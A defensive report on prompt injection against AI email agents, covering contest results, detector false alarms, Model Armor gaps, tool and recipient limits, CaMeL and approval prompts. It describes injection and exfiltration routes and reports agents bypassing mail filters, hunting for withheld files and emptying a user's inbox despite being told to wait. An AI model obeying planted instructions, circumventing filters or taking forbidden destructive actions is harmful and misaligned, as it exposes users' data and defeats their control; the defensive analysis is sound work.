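*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which Microsoft and several partners tested most of these methods. Contestants wrote emails to try to make a simulated email assistant send a message the user had not requested. An email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, no defence detected it, and the assistant then sent the required text to the required address. Contestants knew which defences they faced, received feedback on every attempt and were not penalised for failure. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

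In one scenario, the user asked about a budget, and the attacker had to get a profit forecast out of another email. The table's second column gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded in this scenario when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The third gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all scenarios in the first round. The last column comes from a separate test on 1,000 real emails from the Enron collection.

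| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Attacks detected, first round | Attacks detected, second round | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
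| All together | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | – | 10.0% |

The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks in the first round, yet nearly a third of the teams got past it in the budget scenario. The two figures are compatible because the first is an average over all the attack emails, most of them not written to beat the judge, while a team needed only one email that worked. The number of attempts varied widely between teams, so 506 is a poor guide to how many a particular attacker would need. Needing many attempts is still an obstacle, because someone who sends a victim hundreds of strange emails is likely to attract attention, although an attacker with an account on the same system can practise there first.

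Making an email look harmless enough to evade the detectors also usually made the attack less effective. In the first round, the assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the emails that a defence had detected, but only 4% of those that no defence had detected. Fewer than 1% of all first-round attempts succeeded completely.

The text classifiers did worst. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that real emails contain many instructions, such as a request to send a report or forward a message, and a classifier that looks only at the text can't reliably distinguish these from attacks. They suggest that a detector should check whether an instruction is addressed to the user or to the assistant, and whether the user asked for the resulting action.

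For the second round, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions to the assistant and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. They also removed the special markers that chat models use to separate one speaker's text from another's. A mail filter could easily do the same in its cleaning step, since ordinary emails don't need these markers. No team beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini in that round. Because the organisers made these changes together, they can't tell which helped most.

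A detector's score on a fixed set of attacks usually overstates how well it protects against attackers who know about it and can keep trying. The text classifiers' results partly reflect this, since even the updated version detected only 49% of the second-round attacks. The contest's assistants ran on models that are now old, but this matters less for judging the detectors, because the text classifiers and the judge get the same emails whichever model runs the assistant.

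### Why most alarms are false

Screening suffers most in precision because planted instructions are so rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it catches 0.9 attacks on average and flags about 100 harmless messages. Its precision is 0.9/(0.9 + 100), or about 0.9%, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

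A user who receives 50 messages a day would have a false alarm every two days and a real attack about once in 200 days. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even if a detector caught every attack, only 1% of the messages it flagged would be attacks if it still flagged 1% of harmless mail.

The contest's detectors do worse on this measure, because they flagged more harmless mail:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless mail flagged | Precision, 1 attack in 10,000 | Precision, 1 attack in 100 |
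|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 48% |
| Contest judge, first round | 99.4% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 17% |
| All contest defences | 99.8% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 9% |

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. A company's public support address may attract far more attacks than a private account, and the last column shows how much a higher rate changes the result. If a private account receives 50 emails a day, the judge would flag two or three harmless ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the 10% rate for the combined defences too high for real use without further adjustment.

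If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the detector in the worked example must flag no more than about one harmless message in 11,000 for half its alarms to be real. Few published tests are large enough to confirm a rate that low. The contest's text classifier flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, more than thirty times that limit.

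### Flagging or blocking

When a detector flags a message, the filter can withhold it or pass it on with a warning. AgentCloak only warns. Poehnelt's sample Gmail tool, described in *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor*, sends each email to Google's screening service before the agent can read it. If the service finds a planted instruction, the tool withholds the email and the agent receives an error message instead. If the service finds only sensitive data, such as a password, the tool masks the data and passes on the rest.

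False alarms make blocking a burden on the user. Likely examples are a computer security newsletter that quotes an attack and a colleague's email with a list of instructions for the agent's user. The agent may report the error, but the user then has to open the mailbox and decide whether the email is safe, which is tolerable every second day but becomes tiresome if it happens several times a day.

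A false warning does much less harm, because the model can still summarise the newsletter correctly. People who see the same pointless warning every day stop reading it, but a model doesn't grow used to warnings from one conversation to the next. However, a warning works only if the model then resists the attack, and the filter was added because the model failed to do that. When Wu and colleagues tested a detector that only warned, the attack still succeeded nearly as often as before.

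Whether a filter withholds a suspicious message or only attaches a warning should probably depend on the detector's score. The filter could withhold the few messages with the highest scores, tell the user about them, and attach a warning to the doubtful ones. AgentCloak only lets the user turn detection on or off.

### Google's rule and Model Armor

Google requires applications that can read Gmail messages or their headers to protect against prompt injection, because it classifies the permissions they need as restricted. Developers can use Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening service, or another method. In its security guide for the Workspace MCP servers, Google says that developers who use their own method must document it so that users can accept the risk.

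Neither document sets a minimum detection rate, so a short list of suspicious phrases would seem to meet the wording of the rule as well as a good classifier does. AgentCloak's pattern matching may therefore be enough for Google even if it isn't effective.

Model Armor does not screen MCP traffic until the developer sets it up, which takes four steps:

1. Enable the Model Armor programming interface in the Google Cloud project.
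2. Create a floor setting, which is a minimum set of filters for the whole project, and include Google's MCP servers in it.
3. Choose between "inspect only", which records a detection but lets the content through, and "inspect and block".
4. Turn on the individual filters and set how sensitive each should be.

Google's guide has a sample command that does most of this. It turns on blocking and the filters for malicious links and dangerous content, but leaves out the filter for prompt injection, so a developer who copies it should check that this filter is on. Google Cloud's suggested test won't reveal the omission, because it uses a link from a phishing test site and looks for a record that Model Armor blocked it. Floor settings can also affect other Google Cloud services in the same project, so a change made for the mailbox may alter how an unrelated application behaves.

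Once active, Model Armor screens tool calls and their results, which include the text of the emails. It doesn't check the list of tools or their descriptions. That matters little with Google's own Gmail server, but an agent may also be connected to other servers, and Google Cloud warns about malicious tools from third parties.

Most of Model Armor's filters have three thresholds. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "high" flags only near-certain violations, "medium and above" is a compromise, and "low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. The overview describes the risk of false alarms at these settings as very low, moderate and high, respectively, but gives no rates, so a developer can't work out the precision for a given mailbox in advance. For prompt injection, it suggests that the lowest threshold may be suitable because a missed attack can be so serious, but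 it also recommends starting at medium or high to limit false alarms. Base rates favour starting at medium or high for an agent that reads ordinary mail. Google Cloud recommends trying the settings in "inspect only" mode first, which is the best way to find out how many harmless emails they flag.

#### Gaps in the screening

Model Armor examines each prompt or response without the history of the conversation. It does not decode text in formats such as Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. According to Google Cloud's list of limits, it screens up to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text averaging about four characters) for prompt injection, or roughly 262,000 characters. Few emails are that long, though a thread in which every reply quotes all the earlier ones can be.

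If Model Armor's filter finds nothing in an overlong text, it returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found", according to Google Cloud. What happens to the text then depends on the software that called Model Armor. Software that looks only for a match will treat the two results alike. Poehnelt's sample tool works this way and passes the text on unless the service reports a match. He presents it as a conceptual example, but people copy such examples. A safer tool would treat a skipped check as a failed one and withhold the message.

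#### What the logs keep

Model Armor processes text in memory and then discards it. But Google warns that if the developer turns on logging, the service logs the entire payload, which may expose sensitive information. For mail, the payload is the text of the messages. The sample command turns logging on, and "inspect only" mode is useless without it because detections appear only in the log. A developer who follows the recommended route therefore creates another copy of the mail during the trial period. If a filter like AgentCloak sits between Google's server and the agent, that copy may include messages the filter would have withheld from the agent, because Model Armor will already have examined them.

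The developer should restrict access to the log and delete it when the trial ends. Model Armor is available only in some regions, and Google says that calling it from elsewhere might break data residency rules, which require data to stay in a particular place.

### What stopped the attack in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*

Wu and colleagues tested eleven defences against the email attack that had succeeded in 73.54% of their 480 trials. They repeated all the trials with each defence, on the same six models and four frameworks.

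| Defence | Successful attacks out of 480 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| General warning in the agent's instructions | 348 | 72.50% |
| User's request placed before and after the email | 342 | 71.25% |
| Markers around the email | 347 | 72.29% |
| Spotlighting | 350 | 72.92% |
| Instruction not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 291 | 60.63% |
| Language model asked whether the email is an attack | 341 | 71.04% |
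| Language model asked whether the email tries to override the user | 337 | 70.21% |
| Detector for unverified mailbox claims, with a warning | 334 | 69.58% |
| AlignmentCheck | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | 0 | 0% |

The four general prompt-based methods, which include the markers that Google Cloud recommends, left the success rate between 71% and 73%. The margin of error on the undefended rate is about four percentage points either way, so the test can't distinguish any of the four from no defence. The two general detectors did hardly better, at 70% to 71%.

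The detector that only warned is the closest test of AgentCloak's approach. It used a language model to look for the kind of false claim this attack depends on, and put a warning in front of any email where it found one. The attack still succeeded in 69.58% of trials. It is unclear from this figure whether the detector missed the emails or the agents ignored the warnings. AgentCloak's patterns would probably do no better, because they are not designed for this attack.

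Spam filters are no substitute either. Wu and colleagues ran the 120 different attack emails through the four most downloaded suitable spam and phishing classifiers on Hugging Face, which each flagged between 6 and 11 of them (5.00% to 9.17%). Developers trained these classifiers to recognise mail that deceives people, such as requests for passwords, but the attack emails target software.

These results seem to contradict those of the contest, where a language model acting as judge detected nearly every attack. The difference probably comes from the emails used. Nearly all the contest's attacks tried to make the assistant send a message, and the judge only had to detect emails that pushed for this. The attack by Wu and colleagues resembles the automatic notices that real mail systems send, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also flag genuine notices. A detector's performance on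 one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of its performance on another.

#### Checking actions and facts

The two defences that cut the success rate by roughly half or more examine what the agent is about to do. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, has a model read the agent's visible reasoning and proposed action, and blocks the action if it doesn't fit the user's request. Progent uses rules based on the user's task to limit which tools the agent may use and with which inputs. Both can stop an action even when the email that prompted it looked innocent. They failed in the remaining cases because, once the agent had accepted the false claim in the email, some harmful actions appeared to serve the user's task.

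EmailStateGuard, the researchers' own prototype, checks the claim by querying the mail server over an authenticated connection before any action that depends on the state of the mailbox. If the email says the mailbox is full, for example, the guard compares this with the server's storage figures and blocks the action if they conflict. Even when the claim is true, the guard checks that the tool, recipient and extent of the action fit the user's request, so a full mailbox would not justify sending its contents to a stranger.

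This works better than judging the wording because a genuine notice and a false one can be identical word for word, and no classifier can separate identical texts. The server's records differ between the two cases, and an attacker who can only send email cannot forge them. A filter layer is a good place for this check because it already holds the mailbox credentials and every tool call passes through it.

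With no successes in 480 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% if the trials were independent. Wu and colleagues use a different method and get a slightly higher limit of 0.79%. They note that this limit doesn't account for the reuse of emails, since the 480 trials consisted of 120 emails, each tested on four frameworks. If the outcome depended entirely on the email, the evidence would amount to 120 trials, and the limit would rise to about 2.5%.

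The guard faced the same attack as the other defences, and Wu and colleagues describe no version of the attack written to defeat it. They designed the guard around the weakness that their own attack exploits, so one would expect a perfect result against that attack if the guard works at all. Judging by the contest's figures, attackers who know the defence would probably do better.

The guard's success against false answers may not carry over to other agents. In a quarter of the trials, the attacker only wanted the agent to give the user a false answer, which requires no change to the mailbox, and the guard stopped these attacks too. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the agent delivers its answer by calling an output tool, so the guard can intervene. Many agents write the answer without calling a tool, and a check on tool calls would not cover it. The published results also count only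 attacks, so they don't show how often the guard would block something the user wanted.

The guard's main check covers only claims that a mail server can confirm. Suppose an email in Ariel's name asks the agent to send her the latest budget. The server's records may show whether the message came from her company's domain, but not whether she needs the budget or whether the user would want her to have it. That leaves only the guard's second check, which does much the same thing as Progent, and Progent let through about a quarter of the attacks.

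## Limiting credentials, tools and recipients

Every filter misses something, so a careful design also limits the credentials an agent holds, the tools it can call and the people it can write to. These limits work even when the filters miss a sensitive message or a planted instruction.

### Keeping the mail token away from the agent

AgentCloak encrypts the Gmail tokens and mail passwords it holds, and the agent has only a key to AgentCloak. Someone who steals that key can read the filtered mail until the user revokes the key. A stolen Gmail token would expose the whole mailbox, because requests sent straight to Gmail bypass AgentCloak.

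An agent that can reach a mailbox token can bypass the filter. Suppose AgentCloak blocks a password reset email, but the agent can run commands on a computer where another program has saved a Gmail token. The agent can use that token to fetch the full message from Gmail, including the reset link. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent trying to finish its task may look for withheld messages, as the agent in Antigravity did with the password file.

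An agent can bypass a filter such as AgentCloak if it has another connection to the mailbox. If the user leaves Claude's own Gmail connector on, Claude can use it to read everything the filter withholds. A browser logged in to Gmail also gives the agent access. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that the agent may act in Gmail through its browser even when the user has disconnected the Gmail app. Anyone who installs a filter should therefore turn off every other route from the agent to the mailbox.

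The filter settings need the same protection. The agent's tools can't open AgentCloak's dashboard, but ryanfren recommends Claude Code as the client. Claude Code can run commands, often on the same computer as AgentCloak, which comes with a command-line program that creates keys and resets the dashboard password. An agent with permission to run that program could probably set a new password, log in and turn the filters off.

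Encrypting the stored tokens doesn't solve this problem. As systheno points out in *Gmail MCP Gateway*, the documentation of a similar server, encryption protects backups and stray copies but doesn't protect against someone who can already run code as the server's user. It is safer to run the proxy on another machine, or under a user account that the agent can't use. ryanfren offers a hosted version of AgentCloak, which puts the tokens out of the agent's reach but requires the user to trust whoever operates it.

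AgentCloak's quickest way to connect Gmail creates one more credential to protect. The user publishes a script in their own Google account as a web page that anyone can call, and AgentCloak identifies itself with a secret stored in the script. The filters run in AgentCloak, not in the script, so anyone with the page's address and the secret can read unfiltered mail.

### Removing a tool or refusing its use

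A server can refuse a dangerous request, or it can leave the tool off the list that the model receives. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) argues for the second approach. Considus makes an MCP server for Proton Bridge, a program that lets ordinary mail software read Proton's encrypted mail. The user chooses one of three settings:

- **`readonly`** has no tool that can change mail or files.
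- **`organise`** adds tools for filing, labelling and drafting, but leaves out the five that send mail.
- **`full`** has every tool.

Considus reasons that a refusal stays in the conversation, where a planted instruction can counter it, while no instruction can make a model use a tool it doesn't have. This is convincing when the model decides whether to refuse or can override the refusal. If the server's code always refuses, the refusal blocks the action as reliably as removing the tool. Removing the tool still has an advantage, because a refused agent may try to reach the same result another way.

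An agent may be able to do a missing tool's job with another tool. In June 2026 Google's Gmail server had no tool for deleting mail, but an agent could still move mail to the trash with the labelling tools. These tools could apply the built-in labels `TRASH` and `SPAM`, which Gmail treats much like any other label.

systheno's gateway closes this gap. It lets an agent read and organise several Gmail accounts, and has four layers of protection:

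1. **Tools:** the gateway offers 18 tools, none of which sends, trashes or deletes mail or accepts a web address.
2. **Requests:** its code can make only 14 kinds of request to Gmail, and sending isn't one of them.
3. **Labels:** it refuses to add or remove the `TRASH` and `SPAM` labels.
4. **Scope:** its token has `gmail.modify`, which doesn't allow permanent deletion or changes to settings such as forwarding.

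systheno writes that each layer alone would block a send, but this is true of only the first two. The label rule has nothing to do with sending, and systheno concedes further down that the scope allows it. Two layers in the gateway's own code are still better than one, and systheno tests them with a simulated Gmail that fails if the gateway ever makes a forbidden request.

The gateway limits the actions an agent can take but has no blocklist or redaction, so the agent can read every bank statement in the mailbox. AgentCloak mostly limits what the agent can read.

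c0webster's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP* covers more of a user's data. It is a fork, meaning a modified copy, of a popular server that gives agents access to Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and other Google services. c0webster removed the tools for sending mail and for creating or deleting mail filters, because a filter could forward incoming mail to an attacker. The tools for sharing Drive files are gone too. Agents can still manage the calendar but can't add anyone to an event, since Google emails an invitation to each new attendee, and the invitation could carry private data.

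### Drafts and sending

AgentCloak, c0webster's fork and systheno's gateway all let an agent write drafts but not send them. This keeps most of the convenience, because writing a reply takes much longer than sending it.

Gmail has no scope that allows drafts without sending. Google lets both `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify` send mail, and c0webster's fork requests both. A comment in the fork's documentation describes `gmail.compose` as "for drafts only, NOT sending", and c0webster also cites the absence of `gmail.send` as a reason the server can't send mail. Both claims are wrong by Google's definitions. The fork can't send mail because it has no tool for sending, although its token permits it.

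The distinction matters if the agent can run code, because a hijacked agent could write a program that calls Google directly with the same credentials. c0webster lists this among the fork's remaining risks, calls it the hardest to reduce, and relies on the user to notice. ryanfren makes a similar but smaller mistake, describing AgentCloak's Gmail connection as "read-only access" although it includes `gmail.compose`. AgentCloak's token is safer than the fork's only if it is stored where the agent can't reach it.

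A token with only the `gmail.readonly` scope can't send mail, even if stolen. systheno's gateway offers this scope as an option for each account, and Google then rejects any attempt to change the mailbox. The agent can't save drafts either, so it writes the reply in the chat and the user copies it into Gmail. Read-only access is probably the best choice for someone who mainly wants summaries and answers.

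Drafting also has a weakness because, as systheno acknowledges, the agent can write a misleading draft. A hijacked agent might add private details near the end of a long reply, and a user who reads only the first lines would send them. To reduce this risk, a server could limit the length of drafts. It could also allow only plain text, as systheno's gateway does, because plain text can't contain hidden formatting.

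### Who may receive mail

When AgentCloak fills in a reply's recipients, it takes them from the participants in the thread, so an instruction planted in Ariel's thread can't redirect the reply to an address outside the thread.

Limiting replies to people already in the thread doesn't help if the attacker is one of them. A stranger who emails the user is part of that thread, so a reply goes to the stranger. The same is true of anyone copied in. Users should check a draft's recipients as carefully as its text, because an agent that sees only display names can't warn them that "Ariel" is a stranger using the name of someone they know.

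The Proton server checks the recipients of all outgoing mail against its record of where each address has appeared. The agent may write to an address that has appeared in the From, To, Cc or Reply-To line of a message. The server refuses addresses that have appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. The user keeps a list of exceptions in a configuration file that the agent can't access.

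Six invented cases show how the rule works:

| Where the server has seen the address | Result | Is this what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel's From line | Allowed | Yes |
| The Cc line of Ariel's message | Allowed | Usually |
| The body of a stranger's message, as the place to forward invoices | Refused | Yes |
| A PDF attached to a stranger's message | Refused | Yes |
| The body of a colleague's message, as a new client's contact | Refused | No |
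| A stranger's own From line | Allowed | Not if the stranger is an attacker |

The third case is the attack that Considus set out to stop, and the rule stops it even if the model follows the planted text completely. The last case is a serious gap, because an attacker who wants the data sent to the address they wrote from, or to one they put in the Cc line, already meets the condition. This is easy to do, although the address must be able to receive mail, which makes it harder to impersonate someone else.

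A stricter rule would let the agent send only to addresses the user has already emailed. An attacker can't add an address to that list without first getting a reply. The rule would be more annoying for users who often hear from new people, but they could still answer a new client from a draft.

At first, the Proton server also limits the sender to the user's own address and a second one the user owns for aliases, so an agent can't make a message appear to come from the user's accountant.

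### Why a confirmation flag is weaker

The Proton server won't send anything unless the agent includes `confirmed=true` in the call. The agent should set this flag only after showing the user the exact recipient, subject and text. But the agent sets the flag itself, and the server can't tell whether the user saw anything. Considus calls the flag "a speed bump and not a wall", since an agent tricked by a planted instruction could set it without asking.

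The address rule is stronger because it depends on the server's own record of message headers, which nothing the model writes can change. The flag still catches honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding which Ariel the user meant, and it prompts a cooperative model to stop and check.

A server can also ask the user for confirmation without relying on the model. In one of its modes, *proton-mail-bridge-client*, another Proton server, uses the same `confirmed=true` flag, which the model can set itself, but the server also has a setting that sends the confirmation request to the user through the MCP client. *Proton Mail MCP*, which runs only on Macs, requires a fingerprint, which the model can't provide, before any change to the mailbox and shows the actual recipients and subject in the prompt.

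Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* describes a similar approval step for sending mail and other sensitive actions. The server sends a form to the host, which displays it to the user. For hosts that can't display the form, Google provides a second address that offers only the tools and results that normally work without approval. This is sensible, because otherwise those hosts could send mail without asking. The approval step still relies on the host to show the form to a person and not answer it automatically.

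### Ways out that need no send tool

Removing the send tool takes away the ability to send data out, one of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta, only if the agent has no other way to send data out, and most agents have several.

**Links and images.** If the agent writes a link that includes a private detail and the user clicks it, the detail goes to whoever runs the site. A remote image is worse because many programs load images without a click. A chat window or mail program can prevent these image requests from leaking details by loading images only from trusted sites. Plain-text drafts remove the images but not the links, which many mail programs make clickable.

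c0webster describes two ways the fork still lets an agent leak data through shared documents. The agent can create a document in a folder that an outsider can open, which lets the outsider read it immediately. It can also write private data into a document that an attacker has shared with the user. c0webster's server can't distinguish the attacker's document from one of the user's own, and blocking all edits to shared documents would make the tool much less useful.

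According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to write its web searches. A search for a hotel near the address in a client's email passes that address to the search service, even if the email contains no malicious instructions. Google warns that Gemini's browser may share personal details with the sites it visits.

An agent may write a file to a folder that a service such as Dropbox copies to the internet, or run a program that contacts an outside server. c0webster points out that removing tools from a mail server affects neither.

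A user might connect the agent to other MCP servers, such as ones for a chat service, a task list or a customer database. Through any of these, the agent may be able to write text that an outsider can read. The mail server's maker doesn't know what else the user has connected.

A mail rule that forwards incoming messages keeps working after the conversation ends, and the user may not notice it for months. Google's current server and Anthropic's Gmail connector both have a tool called `create_filter`. If that tool can set up forwarding, using it calls for at least as much caution as sending a single message.

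AgentCloak controls only the tools it provides. It can keep a bank statement away from the agent, but it can't stop the agent from putting Ariel's marketing plan into a web search. The simplest protection is to use a separate agent for mail, with no browser, command line or other MCP servers. That is inconvenient for someone who wants the agent to read an invitation and book the train, so most users will end up giving one agent a mixture of tools.

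### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini do by default

Most people will connect their mail through the assistant they already use, and the company that makes it chooses the defaults. In 2026, all three of the best-known assistants became able to send mail.

| Assistant | What it can do with mail | Default before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Read, draft, send, reply, forward, label, trash, create mail rules | Asks for approval each time |
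| ChatGPT | Read, draft, send | Automatically allows "low-risk" actions; sending may need approval or be refused |
| Gemini Spark | Read, draft, reply, forward, label | Designed to ask for confirmation |

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude asks for approval before sending each message, and that owners of company accounts decide whether their staff may turn this off. The connector's directory page, *Gmail*, lists 24 tools, including those for sending and forwarding mail and creating mail rules. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* emphasizes the option to skip approval. The headline is accurate but could mislead, because a user has to choose that setting.

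OpenAI added sending from ChatGPT's website in June 2026, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*. ChatGPT's default permission is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email as an example of an action that may require additional review, so the default doesn't automatically allow it. Anthropic promises a prompt for every email under its default setting, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI says ChatGPT evaluates each action based on the app's capabilities, the company's policies and its own safety protections, which makes the result harder for a user to predict.

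Google says Gemini is "designed to" ask for confirmation before sending email, in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a page about its agent for longer tasks, but adds that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. *Meet Tasks in Gemini* introduces a free version of such an agent that can also send mail. Its connections to Gmail and other apps are off until the user turns them on. The introduction doesn't explain whether this agent asks before sending as Spark does.

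Attackers can also start some of these agents by sending an email, because OpenAI lets users create tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. If an action in such a task needs approval, the task pauses until the user responds. Google warns that users may not be able to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

These defaults control what the assistant does after it has read the mail. They don't keep a login code or a bank statement away from the model, so they complement a filter like AgentCloak but don't replace it.

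### Tracking where data came from

Progent and EmailStateGuard, the two defences that did best against the email attack by Wu and colleagues, check an action just before the agent performs it. Other designs stop strangers' text from determining which action the agent takes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out the principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In one of their patterns, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything. If the user asks for a reply to Ariel's last email, the list might be "find Ariel's latest message, write a reply, save it as a draft to Ariel". An instruction planted in the message can't add another step, such as forwarding bank statements. It can still affect the content of the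 reply, because the model reads the message while writing it.

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the user asks the agent to send Ariel the document she requested in her last email:

1. A first model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to carry it out.
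2. A second model, which has no tools, reads Ariel's email and extracts the name of the document.
3. The software that runs the program attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares these records with a set of rules. If the document's record doesn't permit Ariel to see it, the software stops the call or asks the user.

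The third and fourth steps are necessary because a planted instruction could still make the second model return the wrong document name. The program would then run as written but send the wrong file.

CaMeL's protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. An earlier version of CaMeL completed 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, so each task costs more and usually takes longer.

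Microsoft's FIDES uses labels in a similar way. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). If the planning model reads an untrusted email, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted and blocks sensitive actions. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email where the planning model can pass it on without reading it. A separate model can answer only yes or no to a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether it mentions a deadline.

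The loss can be much larger for agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) applied the idea to such agents, which kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models. These agents normally look at the screen before every step, so planning everything in advance suits them poorly. Searching and drafting mail are closer to the tasks in AgentDojo.

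Some requests don't fit these designs. If a user says "do whatever Ariel asks in her email", the action depends on what the email says, so the software can only refuse or ask the user. The designs also don't prevent false answers. A planted sentence can still make the second model report that Ariel has cancelled the meeting when she hasn't. Wu and colleagues found that false answers were the easiest goal for their attack to achieve.

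A filter layer can't do all of this alone, because it has access to tool calls and results but not to how the model got from one to the other. The host has to separate the two models. A proxy can still track where some data came from. The Proton server does this on a small scale, labeling email addresses by source and applying a fixed rule when the agent tries to use them.

### Human approval and its limits

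When a system can't determine whether an action is safe, it usually prompts the user for approval. These prompts work best when they are rare and show what the agent is about to do. Most people would notice a request to email their tax return to an unknown address.

Users are less likely to notice a mistake when the recipient is right and the text is wrong. The fingerprint prompt in *Proton Mail MCP* displays the recipients and subject, which would expose a message to a stranger but not an account number in the body of a reply to the right person. When a TechRadar writer tested ChatGPT's sending feature in *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, he clicked "Details" to see the exact email before he clicked "Allow", but a user in a hurry can click "Allow" without checking the details.

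An approval prompt may also let the user skip later prompts. ChatGPT's approval card can include "Always allow" for some personal accounts, though not for actions that require additional safety review. In Gemini Agent, a user can confirm a list of planned tasks with one button. These options save time when the agent works as intended, but one careless click can approve actions the user hasn't looked at.

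Even careful designs can produce too many prompts. Google's server prompts the user for approval, and the host may too, so Google tells developers they can reduce the host's generic prompts to avoid duplicates. The server's prompt is the one to keep, because it comes from outside the agent and shows the action Google will carry out. But the host's prompts may also cover web requests and other tools, which Google's server can't monitor, and turning those off removes a check on other ways data could leave.

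People also approve too much when the question is clear, as most developers did in the coding study that Willison described, so approval is better kept for a few irreversible actions. Archiving and labelling are easy to undo, so systheno's gateway performs them without a prompt and records each change in a log that the user can check. But nobody can reliably recall an email once it has arrived. A saved draft may be the best form of approval for sending mail, because the user reviews the real addresses and full text in their own mail program, and nothing is sent if they forget to look.

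## What filtering leaves exposed

Even if every measure works as intended and the agent can save drafts but not send them, it still reads most of the user's correspondence. The blocklist may catch every bank statement and login code, and redaction may mask every number it has a rule for, but people often write about their most private affairs in ordinary sentences, which neither is designed to catch.

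### Private matters that no rule recognises

AgentCloak's default rules cover banks, government agencies and security alerts, but not doctors, lawyers, employers or relatives. A friend's email about a miscarriage, a landlord's eviction threat or a salary negotiation can get through because neither the sender nor the wording matches a rule. The user can add a clinic's domain to the blocklist, but that stops only the clinic's own mail, not an email in which the user tells a sister about the diagnosis.

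Several uses that ryanfren suggests for AgentCloak depend on mail of this kind, including summarising all correspondence with a property manager, tracking job applications and interviews, and gathering everything from one person before a meeting. If a tenant and a property manager are arguing over a deposit, a useful summary has to include the accusations and the sum the tenant would settle for. In a job search, AgentCloak may mask the salary on offer, but the agent still learns that the user wants to leave their job, which is usually what they would hide from their employer.

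The agent can misuse such knowledge without breaking any rule. ryanfren also suggests asking the agent to draft a reply to every unanswered recruiter message from the past week. Having read all the threads, it could mention one company's offer in its reply to another. The recipient would already be in the thread and the sentence might contain no number, so neither the limit on recipients nor redaction would catch it. Only the user could then notice the disclosure, while reviewing a batch of similar drafts.

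An allowlist protects private mail better because it doesn't depend on detecting which messages are private. An agent that can read only mail labelled for a deposit dispute never receives a diagnosis in an unlabelled email, though it can still read everything in the labelled mail.

Companies have the same problem with confidentiality labels, which protect only the mail that someone has labelled. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to let companies exclude unlabelled sensitive files and emails from its Cowork agent's answers, with release estimated for January 2027. The control will cover only items that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, so it may well miss an email about a merger sent under an unrelated subject line.

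### False answers and deleted mail

A filter controls what the agent reads but does not check what the agent tells the user. An agent can mistake a sarcastic refusal for agreement, or miss the one message in a thread of forty that rescheduled the meeting. Wu and colleagues showed that attackers can also cause false answers. People usually ask for a summary to avoid opening the thread, so an error can go unnoticed until someone acts on it.

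The filter can also cause errors. ryanfren suggests having the agent compare sent mail with replies to find unanswered messages. Suppose the user wrote to a tax office and the office replied from a `.gov` address. AgentCloak blocks the reply but probably not the user's question, so the agent finds no answer and may draft a reminder. A careful model could use AgentCloak's count of withheld messages to warn the user that an answer may exist.

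Deletion is a more drastic harm. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that an agent had started emptying her inbox. She was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work through a user's mail, calendar and other accounts with little supervision. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected her much larger main inbox and asked which messages it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

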